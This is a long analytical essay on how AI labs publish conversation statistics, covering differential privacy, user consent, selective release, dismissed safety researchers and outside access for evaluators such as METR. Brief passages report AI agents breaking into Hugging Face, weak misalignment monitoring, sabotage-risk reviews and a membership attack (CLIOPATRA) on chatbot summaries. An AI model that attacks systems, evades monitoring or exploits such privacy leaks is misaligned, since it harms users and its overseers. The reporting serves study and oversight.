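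The summaries lost many topics when Liu and colleagues tried this on public chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics in summaries from a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in URANIA's summaries. Each ε in the table is the sum of the values for the separate steps.

| Total ε | Topics that URANIA also found |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
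| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting allowed a factor of about 148, and at that setting URANIA lost nearly all the topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to about 300. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to how URANIA chooses the centres, so a better way of choosing them might retain more.

The summaries also became vaguer. One user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The non-private version put the conversation in a group about Russian language support, but URANIA put it in one called "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model that compared the two kinds of summary preferred URANIA's 62% to 70% of the time, though this is better evidence about using a model as the judge than about URANIA. When a model scored each kind separately out of 5, both averaged below 1.4.

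Liu and colleagues also tried a simple attack on both systems to test whether the summaries revealed the presence of one sensitive conversation. The attack scored 0.53 against URANIA and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect detection. A failed attack is limited evidence that a system is private. Clio looked nearly as safe as URANIA in this test, but CLIOPATRA, a stronger attack, exposed a much larger weakness in Clio.

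Annamalai and colleagues then tried CLIOPATRA on URANIA. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's guesses were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, all the guesses were right when the system ran on Qwen. So the noise helped in practice at ε = 25, even though the mathematical guarantee is almost meaningless at that level. But a better attack could succeed more often than this one did.

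Google has since used URANIA on real data with a far stricter privacy limit. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. The researchers sorted the conversations into roughly 800 groups, such as restaurant menus and floor plans, without anyone looking at an image or a prompt. The total ε for all the published statistics is at most 0.04.

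Random sampling makes such a low figure easier to reach, because most conversations never enter the analysis. If a lab samples each conversation with 1% probability and analyses the sample at ε = 1, the guarantee for any one conversation is about ε = 0.017. Many of the study's results are also answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a user asked for different lighting, and these need less noise than open-ended topics.

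Still, the noise prevented Tucker-Ray and colleagues from precisely comparing the length and wording of prompts in different categories. Their guarantee also covers a single conversation rather than a person. It weakens to ε = 1, which is still strong, for someone with 25 conversations in the data, and to ε = 10 for someone with 250. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations at once as an open problem.

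Google hasn't adopted this method for everything. Its ATLAS study relies on removing personal details and other heuristic protections, as Annamalai and colleagues note. A lab could reasonably publish counts with differential privacy and have people review a smaller number of written summaries. The summaries would still carry some of the risk that CLIOPATRA exposed.

### What users have agreed to

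Privacy policies allow labs to do much more with conversations than compile statistics from them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* examined the policies of six US developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. Most, but not all, let users opt out of training. Four appeared to train on children's chats. OpenAI spread its rules over at least six documents, so few of its users can have known everything they were agreeing to.

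Publishing statistics about conversations usually threatens privacy less than training on them, because a model can memorise and repeat parts of its training data. But users may know less about the publishing. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells them that the company may share aggregate findings with the public, but they would have to look for the page to learn this. Anthropic included Claude Code users only if they had agreed to let it train on their data, but it describes no such condition for the roughly 500,000 chat conversations in the 2026 pilot.

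People can also consent without understanding the risk. After Li reported that the scientists had been re-identified, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". However, the interview script for the general workforce included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic clarified its description of the consent but, according to Li, had taken no further action by January 8, 2026.

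People's stated views on privacy do not reliably show what they would accept. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) combined the answers of 1,000 people from five studies of data sharing with AI systems. What people said about privacy in general was often not the best guide to what they shared. One participant agreed that it was bothersome when online companies asked for personal information, but reported often giving chatbots details such as a name or email address. Even when given people's attitudes, experience and, where available, demographics, the best of nine AI models correctly predicted only 40.4% of their answers.

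Someone who describes their symptoms to a chatbot wants medical advice and has agreed at most to what is needed to get it, so a company would be wrong to take such behaviour as proof that people don't mind how their conversations are used. The studies that Flemings and Annavaram used mostly asked about giving data to chatbots or letting other people see it, which is different from asking whether a lab may count a conversation in a published statistic. Many people might find that harmless if someone explained it to them.

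Labs could ask users for permission and include only those who agree, but the statistics would then describe the people who agreed rather than all users. If programmers make up 20% of users and are twice as likely as others to agree, they would make up a third of the sample. Letting people opt out would probably distort the results less, since most people leave default settings alone, but this also makes staying in weaker evidence of consent than opting in.

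Neither approach covers people whom users mention in a conversation. Several of the artificial chats in the CLIOPATRA experiments are about a father, a daughter or a friend, as many real medical questions are. The person who is ill may never have used the chatbot.

Business customers get stronger protection, since Anthropic's pilot and OpenAI's Signals both left them out. Companies can negotiate contracts, and many would refuse to buy a product that put their plans into someone else's research. But the exclusion doesn't fully protect them, because employees also use personal accounts for work. An engineer who asks about an unannounced product from a free account could be in the sample without the employer knowing. This may be why Anthropic's threat model still covers company secrets.

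## Who decides what a lab publishes

A lab may choose not to publish a finding even when it could do so without exposing anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures that made them look bad, so the criticism that AI companies release only what they want people to see is not literally true. But the companies choose the questions, the wording and the timing, and they have published much more about how people use AI than about how often it causes harm.

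### From a question to a release

Suppose an economist at a lab finds that accounting firms that use its model heavily have cut their hiring of trainees by 20%. Several departments may ask for changes before publication. The lawyers ask whether the lab's contracts with the firms allow the study. The privacy team removes the regional figures because one region has only three firms. The communications team prefers a headline about firms "hiring for judgement", and an executive wants to wait until the company launches its new product for accountants. Four months later, the lab announces that accounting firms are changing whom they hire, without mentioning the 20% cut.

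Nobody in this example lied, and each request could have had a good reason. But outsiders see only the final version, so they can't tell whether each change protected the customers or the lab.

Much of what the public knows about how labs decide what to publish comes from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what it published. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought considerable control over what outside evaluators can publish.

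A lab can be right to withhold a result. In its 2026 pilot, Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it thought the answers were misleading. Softening a result is harder to defend. Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that METR, which had seen the private figures behind that statement, thought readers would have learned more from a speedup of "roughly two".

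Choosing which questions to study may matter more than any later change, because a lab has no findings to withhold on a question it never studied. The Anthropic Institute developed its research agenda with staff from across the company and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic working for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic calls it a "living agenda" and expects to revise it. This lets researchers respond to new evidence, but an awkward question could also be dropped without anyone having to explain why.

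### The case for publishing

A lab can see work changing months before the change appears in official statistics. If the use of AI for bookkeeping tripled in the spring, a college could change its courses by the autumn instead of waiting for employment data. But early signals are often wrong. The increase might come from a single popular app, and students who gave up accounting because of it would be harmed by the mistake. That is a good reason to publish the uncertainty along with the figure rather than withhold the figure, since students would still have to choose a course and would know even less without it.

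Governments also need to see the evidence behind a lab's conclusions, especially about safety. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way of measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't examine. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants largely agree on what counts as profit. Experts have no such agreement on what would show that a model is safe, so those outside the labs need to see the evidence to debate it.

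Labs can reply that some evidence is too sensitive to publish. In November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the information could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that the risk of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence, but doesn't prevent a lab from showing it to a committee in confidence. His argument is fair, although each additional reader makes a leak slightly more likely.

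Regular publication can also help correct rumours. If a popular video claimed that a chatbot was telling thousands of people to stop taking their medication, only the company could count the conversations. But few people would believe a company that released figures only to deny accusations. A denial is much more convincing if the company already publishes the same figure every quarter, even when it gets worse.

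Finally, the public may have a claim on this knowledge because it comes from the public's own use. Researchers have no good substitute for a lab's records. That makes the claim stronger than it would be for a supermarket's sales figures, which also come from customers but which nobody thinks the supermarket has to publish, because researchers can find out what people eat in other ways, such as surveys. The claim extends only to totals, since people talk to a chatbot to get answers, not to inform the public. Users have the strongest claim to information about harm, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, and a weaker claim to know how often it drafts emails.

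### The case against

Totals that identify no person can still expose a business. If only one company in a region makes aircraft engines, a sudden rise in questions about cracked turbine blades would point to that company. The lab can avoid this by leaving out the region, so this risk justifies withholding a breakdown, but rarely the whole finding.

Lawyers may have a stronger objection to publishing. A lab that publishes how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning creates a record that it knew about the danger, and a bereaved family could use the figure in court. Fear of lawsuits might even lead a company to stop counting these users. But courts can order companies to hand over internal records, so keeping the figure secret offers limited protection. A company that decided not to count would have to defend that decision too.

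Published findings could also help people misuse the models, but as with regular harm reports, that is mainly a reason to leave out the details of what gets past the safeguards.

Some figures also work as advertising. OpenAI reported that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Critics cited this as an example of the positive findings the company prefers to highlight, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Even a true figure can mislead buyers if a salesperson quotes it without saying how the company measured it. Labs could reduce the problem by publishing less flattering results alongside such figures, such as how long people spend correcting the AI's mistakes.

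The more careful a company's study is, the more likely people are to treat it as a description of AI in general. A minister who read only Anthropic's 2025 figures would have thought more than a third of chatbot use was coding, whereas OpenAI's figure was about 4%. "No single company report tells the whole story," Shayne Longpre, who co-led the AI Observatory's research, told Guo. This is a better argument for getting more companies to publish than for asking Anthropic to stop.

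### Do labs publish only what they want seen?

Guo reported in MIT Technology Review in August 2026 that AI researchers accuse companies of releasing only the data they want the public to see. Several disclosures are counterexamples. OpenAI published an estimate that implied more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning. Researchers at Anthropic reported that potentially harmful conversations had become more common over a year. OpenAI's Signals data shows work making up a shrinking share of ChatGPT use, a trend that a company selling to businesses would be unlikely to advertise. In May 2026, after Anthropic had given it non-public material for a review, METR published its view that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion.

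OpenAI released its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users while announcing an update that it said had improved the model's responses. A company may be more willing to publish a problem when it can say it has fixed most of it.

It can also be hard to tell which results a company would welcome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Yet Anthropic's January 2026 report found that people were slightly more likely to work with Claude than to hand it a whole task, and Axios summed up the impact on jobs as "more evolution than apocalypse". The researchers evidently didn't just repeat the chief executive's message. But a determined critic could explain either kind of result as self-interest, since a mild one may reassure employees and regulators, while a dramatic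 one may attract investors.

The subjects that companies choose to cover are better evidence. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see what 13 organisations had made public. It concluded that the public has more information than ever on AI use and possible effects on jobs, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading organisations had made significant progress on sharing usage information and moderate progress on reporting incidents and breaches of their rules. The others had made limited progress on incidents, and the report rates their progress on usage as limited in one place and moderate in another.

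This gap could exist because companies hide bad news or because harm is harder to measure, as the estimates of mental health crises show it often is. But difficulty of measurement can't explain every omission. Partnership on AI also found that companies had warned of risks to entry-level workers but had published no research on the abuse of workers or on how companies source their labour. A company can find out which contractors it pays and under what conditions they work without using a classifier.

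Tom Cunningham, an economist who co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT*, left OpenAI in September 2025, the month that study came out, and has since joined METR. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing rigorous research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek, which drew on reporting by WIRED. At least one other member of the economic research team had also left. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research until October 2024, had also complained that it was hard to publish on some important topics.

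OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should still discuss hard subjects, but argued that people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it also puts AI into the world.

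Kwon has a point that a company announcing that its product will put people out of work should also have some idea of how to help them. But if OpenAI waited to publish until it had a plan, governments would have less time to make their own. OpenAI's reply that it has expanded the team doesn't answer the accusation, because a larger team can still avoid a subject. Outsiders can't check the accusation, though, because it describes a general reluctance rather than a particular study that OpenAI blocked, and several of the people making it are anonymous.

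OpenAI has published its Signals data for anyone to reuse. It also brings in university economists part-time, as "Economists in Residence", to lead their own research. This gives outsiders more say over which questions are studied. This arrangement would protect unwelcome findings only if the economists could also publish them without OpenAI's approval. Some may also avoid embarrassing the company for fear of losing their access.

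There is good evidence that labs favour some subjects over others, and some evidence that they discourage research on economic harm. Nobody can tell from published results alone how many finished studies labs have withheld.

### Why the unpublished results matter

Suppose a lab tracks 20 measures of how its model affects work, and none of them has really changed. The lab tests each one at the 5% level, which means that a measure with no real change has a 5% chance of appearing to have changed. The chance that a test correctly finds nothing is 0.95, so if the tests are independent:

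chance of at least one false result = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a lab runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level and AI has no effect on anything it measures, it still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" change. If it publishes only that one, readers who don't know about the other 19 tests will think the result had only a one in 20 chance of occurring by coincidence. A lab that publishes only improvements still has a 40% chance of finding a false one.

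| Measures tested | Chance of at least one false change | Chance of at least one false improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |

The chances are lower if the measures tend to move together, as the number of messages and the number of sessions would. Readers who knew the lab had run 20 tests could correct for the number of tests by dividing the 5% threshold by 20 and accepting only results significant at the 0.25% level. This would bring the chance of any false result back to about 5%.

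Readers need to see a lab's other tests to judge a barely significant result. Anthropic, for example, found a barely significant slowdown in the hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI. It published this finding together with the tests that found no clear effect, so readers know that it came from one of several tests.

A lab can mislead people by choosing which true results to publish, even in a study of a million conversations, where random error is rarely the problem. Suppose AI saves workers an hour a day in ten occupations and slows them down by an hour a day in ten others of the same size. If the lab reports only the first ten, every figure it publishes will be correct, but readers would be wrong to conclude that AI saves time overall.

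### Staff who share information

Employees may know about results that their company hasn't released, but they can be fired for sharing them. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine its internal records of the attack, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak was the technical contact for that work.

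OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. But it has not made the specific reasons public (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

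The three gave their own account in social media posts and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and never shared the company's intellectual property |
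| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes |

Both sides' accounts could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a written rule while working in a way their colleagues considered normal. Wang's case has little to do with outside evaluators, which fits OpenAI's statement that the problem was broader. But Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, which would have made it hard for him to defend himself. METR declined to comment. Without the details of what the three did, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

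Whatever the reasons, the dismissals may discourage other staff from sharing information. An employee who wonders whether to show METR an awkward chart now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over how they handled information, but not exactly what they did wrong, so the safest choice is to keep the chart private. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo that it shared with NPR, OpenAI said that it "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and didn't fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI could show that it meant this by publishing the rules.

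Labs need some secrecy. An employee who could release anything they considered important might expose users' conversations or the design of an unreleased model. Leaks are also selective, because the person leaking decides what the public sees. The three deny being the source of a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model. They say the article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor.

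It was also unclear in 2024 what OpenAI let its researchers disclose. That year, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed two other researchers, and that it was unclear what they had leaked.

### Making omissions visible

Government statisticians usually announce the dates of their releases in advance, which makes it hard for a minister to delay bad news. A lab could do the same. If it promised figures on the first Monday of every quarter, people would notice a missing release. The lab would also have to keep its definitions fixed, so that it couldn't switch to a better-looking measure when results got worse. It would also help if labs used the same definitions. AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reported that the two companies use different units for the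 speed of their progress and disagree on when to slow down. Fixed definitions do become outdated, however, as is happening with OpenAI's Signals series now that programmers are moving to Codex.

Labs could also register their questions in advance. Medical researchers often record the main question of a trial before they see the results, so that they can't later pick whichever result looks best. If a lab registered 20 questions, had to publish an answer to each, and found an apparent change in only one, readers would know that the change was probably a coincidence. This works only if the researchers haven't already looked at the data.

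Announcing a question in advance could also help an attacker plant conversations in the study, which is why Anthropic reveals its sampling dates only afterwards. A lab could avoid this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of each plan before the study, a short code that would change if anyone altered the plan. After the study, the lab would release the plan, and readers could check that it matched the code. They could also count the codes and ask about any plan that was never released.

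Published code and data let outsiders find mistakes and try other methods. Outsiders could reanalyse Anthropic's comparison of engineers who had and hadn't adopted agents, for example, if the company released the data with personal details removed. But reanalysis is limited to what a lab has released, so it wouldn't reveal a study that the lab had dropped.

Someone would therefore have to see the unpublished work and judge whether the lab had good reason to withhold it. Outside reviewers don't necessarily do this. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR saw some of that evidence, but said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not examined whether Anthropic's decision to leave it out of the report was appropriate.

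The Long-Term Benefit Trust could guard against selective release at Anthropic. It helped develop the Institute's agenda, and Anthropic expects the Institute's work to become an important source of information for the trust. It also has some influence over the company because it appoints some of the directors. But the trust would need a complete list of finished studies, including any that Anthropic dropped, and the power to publish them or at least to object in public. The agenda includes neither. The trust would also depend on Anthropic for its information, and it has no say over other labs.

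A lab could at least publish how many finished studies it had withheld each year and a general reason for each, such as privacy or security. That would reveal very little to competitors. Anthropic has already accepted something similar for its outside evaluator, METR. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it.

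## Letting outside researchers and evaluators in

Even a lab that committed to release dates and registered its questions would still be choosing the questions. Under mediated access, outsiders set the questions, the company runs the analysis, and only aggregates leave the company. Anthropic gave three outside research groups this kind of access to its usage data in 2026. Evaluators such as METR have seen internal reports and unreleased models, on terms that vary by project.

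### What researchers asked for in 2024

Nicholas argued in 2024 that governments and companies were making decisions about AI without knowing how people used it. For example, after researchers found that chatbots often gave wrong information about US elections, including the wrong polling places, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections in any country. Nobody outside Google knew how many people had been asking such questions, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the ban mostly prevented mistakes or mostly made it harder for people to inform themselves.

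Nicholas suggested that companies could make data donation easier by adding a button for sharing conversations with researchers. Researchers could also collect donations through browser extensions, without the companies' help. Companies could ask experts in fields such as health care and education which figures would be useful in the companies' own reports.

A company can give researchers direct access to chat logs or run their queries for them, as Anthropic did in its pilot. Direct access is riskier for privacy, and Nicholas doubted that technical protections would always be enough to justify it.

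### How the 2026 pilot worked

Anthropic worked with the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. It chose groups with expertise it lacked, and ones it already knew and trusted to cope with a rough first attempt. Choosing familiar groups was sensible for a trial, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a critic it had never worked with.

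The partnerships began in February. According to the Anthropic appendix, each team wrote a proposal and a set of questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as whether Claude pushes back on the user at any point. Anthropic's staff helped with the wording and checked for legal risks. The teams then tested their questions on the public dataset WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers.

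After a final round of changes and a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran each team's questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai. METR studied Claude Code sessions from a period that included the release of a new model, so it could compare use before and after. Anthropic's staff read every category before passing on the results, and the teams had about 60 days to analyse them and write a first draft.

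Anthropic could review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The last two could be applied broadly, since a company can dispute the accuracy of almost any finding it dislikes. The agreements explicitly allow the teams to publish inconvenient findings, and Anthropic says it asked for corrections only to descriptions of how its tool works.

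Anthropic also released the exact results that the teams received. This protects the researchers better than a promise does, because a company can't easily suppress a finding that anyone can look up in the data.

### What the three teams found

By early December 2026, only the Stanford team had published its full write-up. Anthropic had shared early results from the other two teams and said their write-ups were unfinished.

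The Stanford team found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves, and in 2025 Anthropic's engineers said they did so.

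People directed the work in just under three quarters of conversations, and they changed what Claude wrote more often than they used it unaltered. If half of all conversations involve consequential work and people direct three quarters, then at least a quarter must be both consequential and directed by people. But the quarter that people didn't direct could all be consequential too, so the overall percentages don't show whether people supervise Claude more closely when more is at stake.

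The Stanford team also found that friction was common and often useful, because a disappointing answer led people to explain what they wanted. However, the people who keep asking for changes may be those who care most about the result. A conversation also rarely shows how well the finished contract or letter worked.

The Oxford team studied how people seem to feel while using Claude. People tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. They seemed more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. The patterns among states such as absorption and frustration resembled those in a separate study of everyday internet browsing.

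These results don't establish that Claude's manner changes how people feel, since Claude may be warm because the user is friendly. Claude also judged both sides of each conversation from the same text. If it tends to label Claude as warm and the user as positive in any cheerful exchange, the two labels will appear together even if the user felt nothing in particular. Anthropic's accuracy figures for the tool don't cover these judgements, so these findings are the least certain of the three.

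METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compared that estimate with the actual time. In the preliminary results, newer models appear to save considerably more time than older ones. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers.

Claude's guesses of how long tasks take without AI can be correlated with the true times and still be far too high. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI, 40 with an older model and 30 with a newer one, so the true speed-ups are 1.5 and 2. If Claude always guesses twice the true time without AI, METR would measure speed-ups of 3 and 4. Both would be too high, but the newer model would still correctly appear a third faster. METR's method is therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how much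 time each saves. Even the comparison could be wrong if people give newer models harder tasks and Claude overestimates those by more.

Anthropic put METR in touch with its economists, who had studied a similar question about Claude Code. Anthropic says the contact improved both teams' work. That contact may also make the two studies more alike, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than if the teams had never spoken.

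### What went wrong

Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive. Staff had to help design each study, review it and read every category, and this work grows with each new partner. Computing was probably not the main expense. At the 2024 estimate of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, one pass over 250,000 would cost about $122, although more questions or a better model would raise that.

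Some questions also worked on WildChat but not on Claude conversations, and the teams couldn't read those conversations to find out why. Anthropic is looking for better ways to develop questions in advance. One possibility is to test them on conversations that Claude users donate and agree to let researchers read.

Anthropic shared most of the results that described misuse, but it altered or removed categories that described how people had got around its safeguards, and told the teams why. The table gives the figures from the Anthropic appendix.

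| Team | Categories altered or removed | Share of conversations in those categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

For Stanford, the affected categories were on average more than twice as large as a typical category. Claude tends to name a category after the most worrying conversations in it, so these figures don't show that 4% of conversations involved attempts to get past the safeguards.

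The Oxford figures exclude the question whose answers Anthropic withheld entirely. If the team had asked ten open-ended questions, losing one would have removed a tenth of its open-ended results, far more than the 3.33% in the table. Anthropic may well have been right that the wording had misled Claude, but it could have given the team the answers with a warning and let the researchers decide whether to use them.

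### Two earlier attempts at Facebook

Facebook had already tried two ways of working with academics. In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily founded Social Science One. Foundations would pay for the research, academics would help choose the projects, and Facebook would supply the data but have no right to approve the papers. These terms gave researchers more formal independence than they had in Anthropic's pilot.

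The main dataset didn't arrive until February 2020. It covered about 38 million links shared on Facebook, with noise added to the counts for differential privacy. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its US users, because it had included only people whose political leanings it could detect. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures didn't match Facebook's published report on its most viewed content.

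An omission like this can badly distort a result. Suppose half of users have a detectable leaning, and 20% of them saw a certain false story, while 4% of the rest did. Then 12% of all users saw it, but a researcher with the faulty data would report 20%.

Facebook, now Meta, worked with 17 academics on a series of experiments for the 2020 US election. The academics took no money from the company, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' content. Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who observed the project, wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the research was trustworthy but that the project was not a model for future work. He called the arrangement "independence by permission". Outsiders had to rely on Meta's staff to know what data existed, and so what they could ask for.

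In one of the experiments, some users saw a chronological feed instead of Facebook's usual one, with no detectable effect on political polarisation. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed the usual feed around the election, and that users' exposure to misinformation had fallen by at least 24%. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm, and might have given a different result at another time.

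Mediated access avoids some of these problems. Anthropic didn't have to work out how to release a huge dataset safely, so its partners had results within about six months instead of nearly two years. Its figures had no added noise, but they also lack the formal privacy guarantee that noise can provide. The three teams also wrote their papers without co-authors from Anthropic.

But the teams depended on Anthropic to draw the sample correctly. If Anthropic had left out half of its users by mistake, the teams could not have detected this from the categories. Researchers could look for such errors using Giglietto's approach, by comparing the pilot's data with the Anthropic Economic Index for the same weeks.

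The researchers also depended on Anthropic to tell them about anything unusual during the sampling period. METR knew about the new model because Anthropic had picked the dates to include its release. A small change to Claude's instructions could affect how people respond to it, but the Oxford team wouldn't know to ask about one. The pilot had no one like Wagner to watch how the company and the researchers worked together. Imperial College London's auditors checked only whether the results exposed users.

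### Who controls each kind of access

The table compares the main ways of letting outsiders study what a lab knows. For evaluators, it uses the terms of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

| | Who sets the question | Who sees the raw records | Who can block a finding | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Researchers | Anyone | Nobody | The dataset's makers and users |
| Donated histories | Researchers | The research team | Nobody at the company | Researchers |
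| Research interface | Researchers, within its limits | Researchers, if the company includes them | The company, by limiting or closing it | Varies |
| Secure research room | Researchers, usually with approval | Approved researchers, on controlled computers | Whoever checks the results | Varies |
| Mediated access (2026 pilot) | Researchers, with Anthropic's approval | No outside researcher | Anthropic, on four grounds | Anthropic, for the computing |
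| Evaluator access | The evaluator and the company | The evaluator, for some internal data | Anthropic, by redacting non-public information | METR, apart from free tokens |

Government statistics offices let approved researchers study sensitive records, such as tax data, on controlled computers in secure rooms, and staff check any results before they leave the room. Nicholas suggested a similar arrangement for chat logs, called a data clean room. It would largely solve the WildChat problem, because a researcher could read a few hundred Claude conversations and fix a badly worded question within days. But strangers would then be reading private conversations, which Anthropic Insights was built to avoid. A lab could include only conversations from users who had agreed to this, though those users might not be typical.

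A research interface lets a researcher's software request data directly from a company's software, so many people can work at once. Nicholas wanted social media companies to add information about AI use to the interfaces they already had. But companies can withdraw access. Twitter ended free access to its interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to follow public posts. An interface for chatbot data would need limits on repeated requests, since someone could compare two nearly identical results to learn about the few people who appear in only one of them.

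### What evaluators see and what they can publish

Researchers can learn a lot about chatbot use from aggregate data, but an evaluator checking whether a lab's safeguards work needs to see the safeguards, the tests and the failures. METR has done this kind of work for several companies, with different access and publication rights each time.

| Published in 2026 | What METR had | What companies could do to the text |
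|---|---|---|
| May, report on four companies | Internal models and non-public evidence | Decide which non-public evidence to disclose |
| September, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it |
| October, misalignment review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact any part or veto publication |
| November, research speed-up | Eleven weeks of access and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information |

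METR's May report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR gave each company a private report and published a joint one. The companies chose which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement. For Mythos 5.1, by contrast, METR drafted a summary for Anthropic to publish, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

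In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) showed how much a reader can miss without the internal version. The reviewers' best guess, like Anthropic's conclusion, was that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models had been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

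Anthropic could have vetoed this criticism but didn't redact any of it. An unused veto still matters because readers see only the reviews a company allows to appear. If Anthropic had blocked this one, they might never have learned that METR had written it. Jurkovic and colleagues also had access only to the internal report, so they had to judge the monitoring from Anthropic's description of it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had shared drafts with and without redactions, which lets a reviewer judge whether the cuts change the conclusion.

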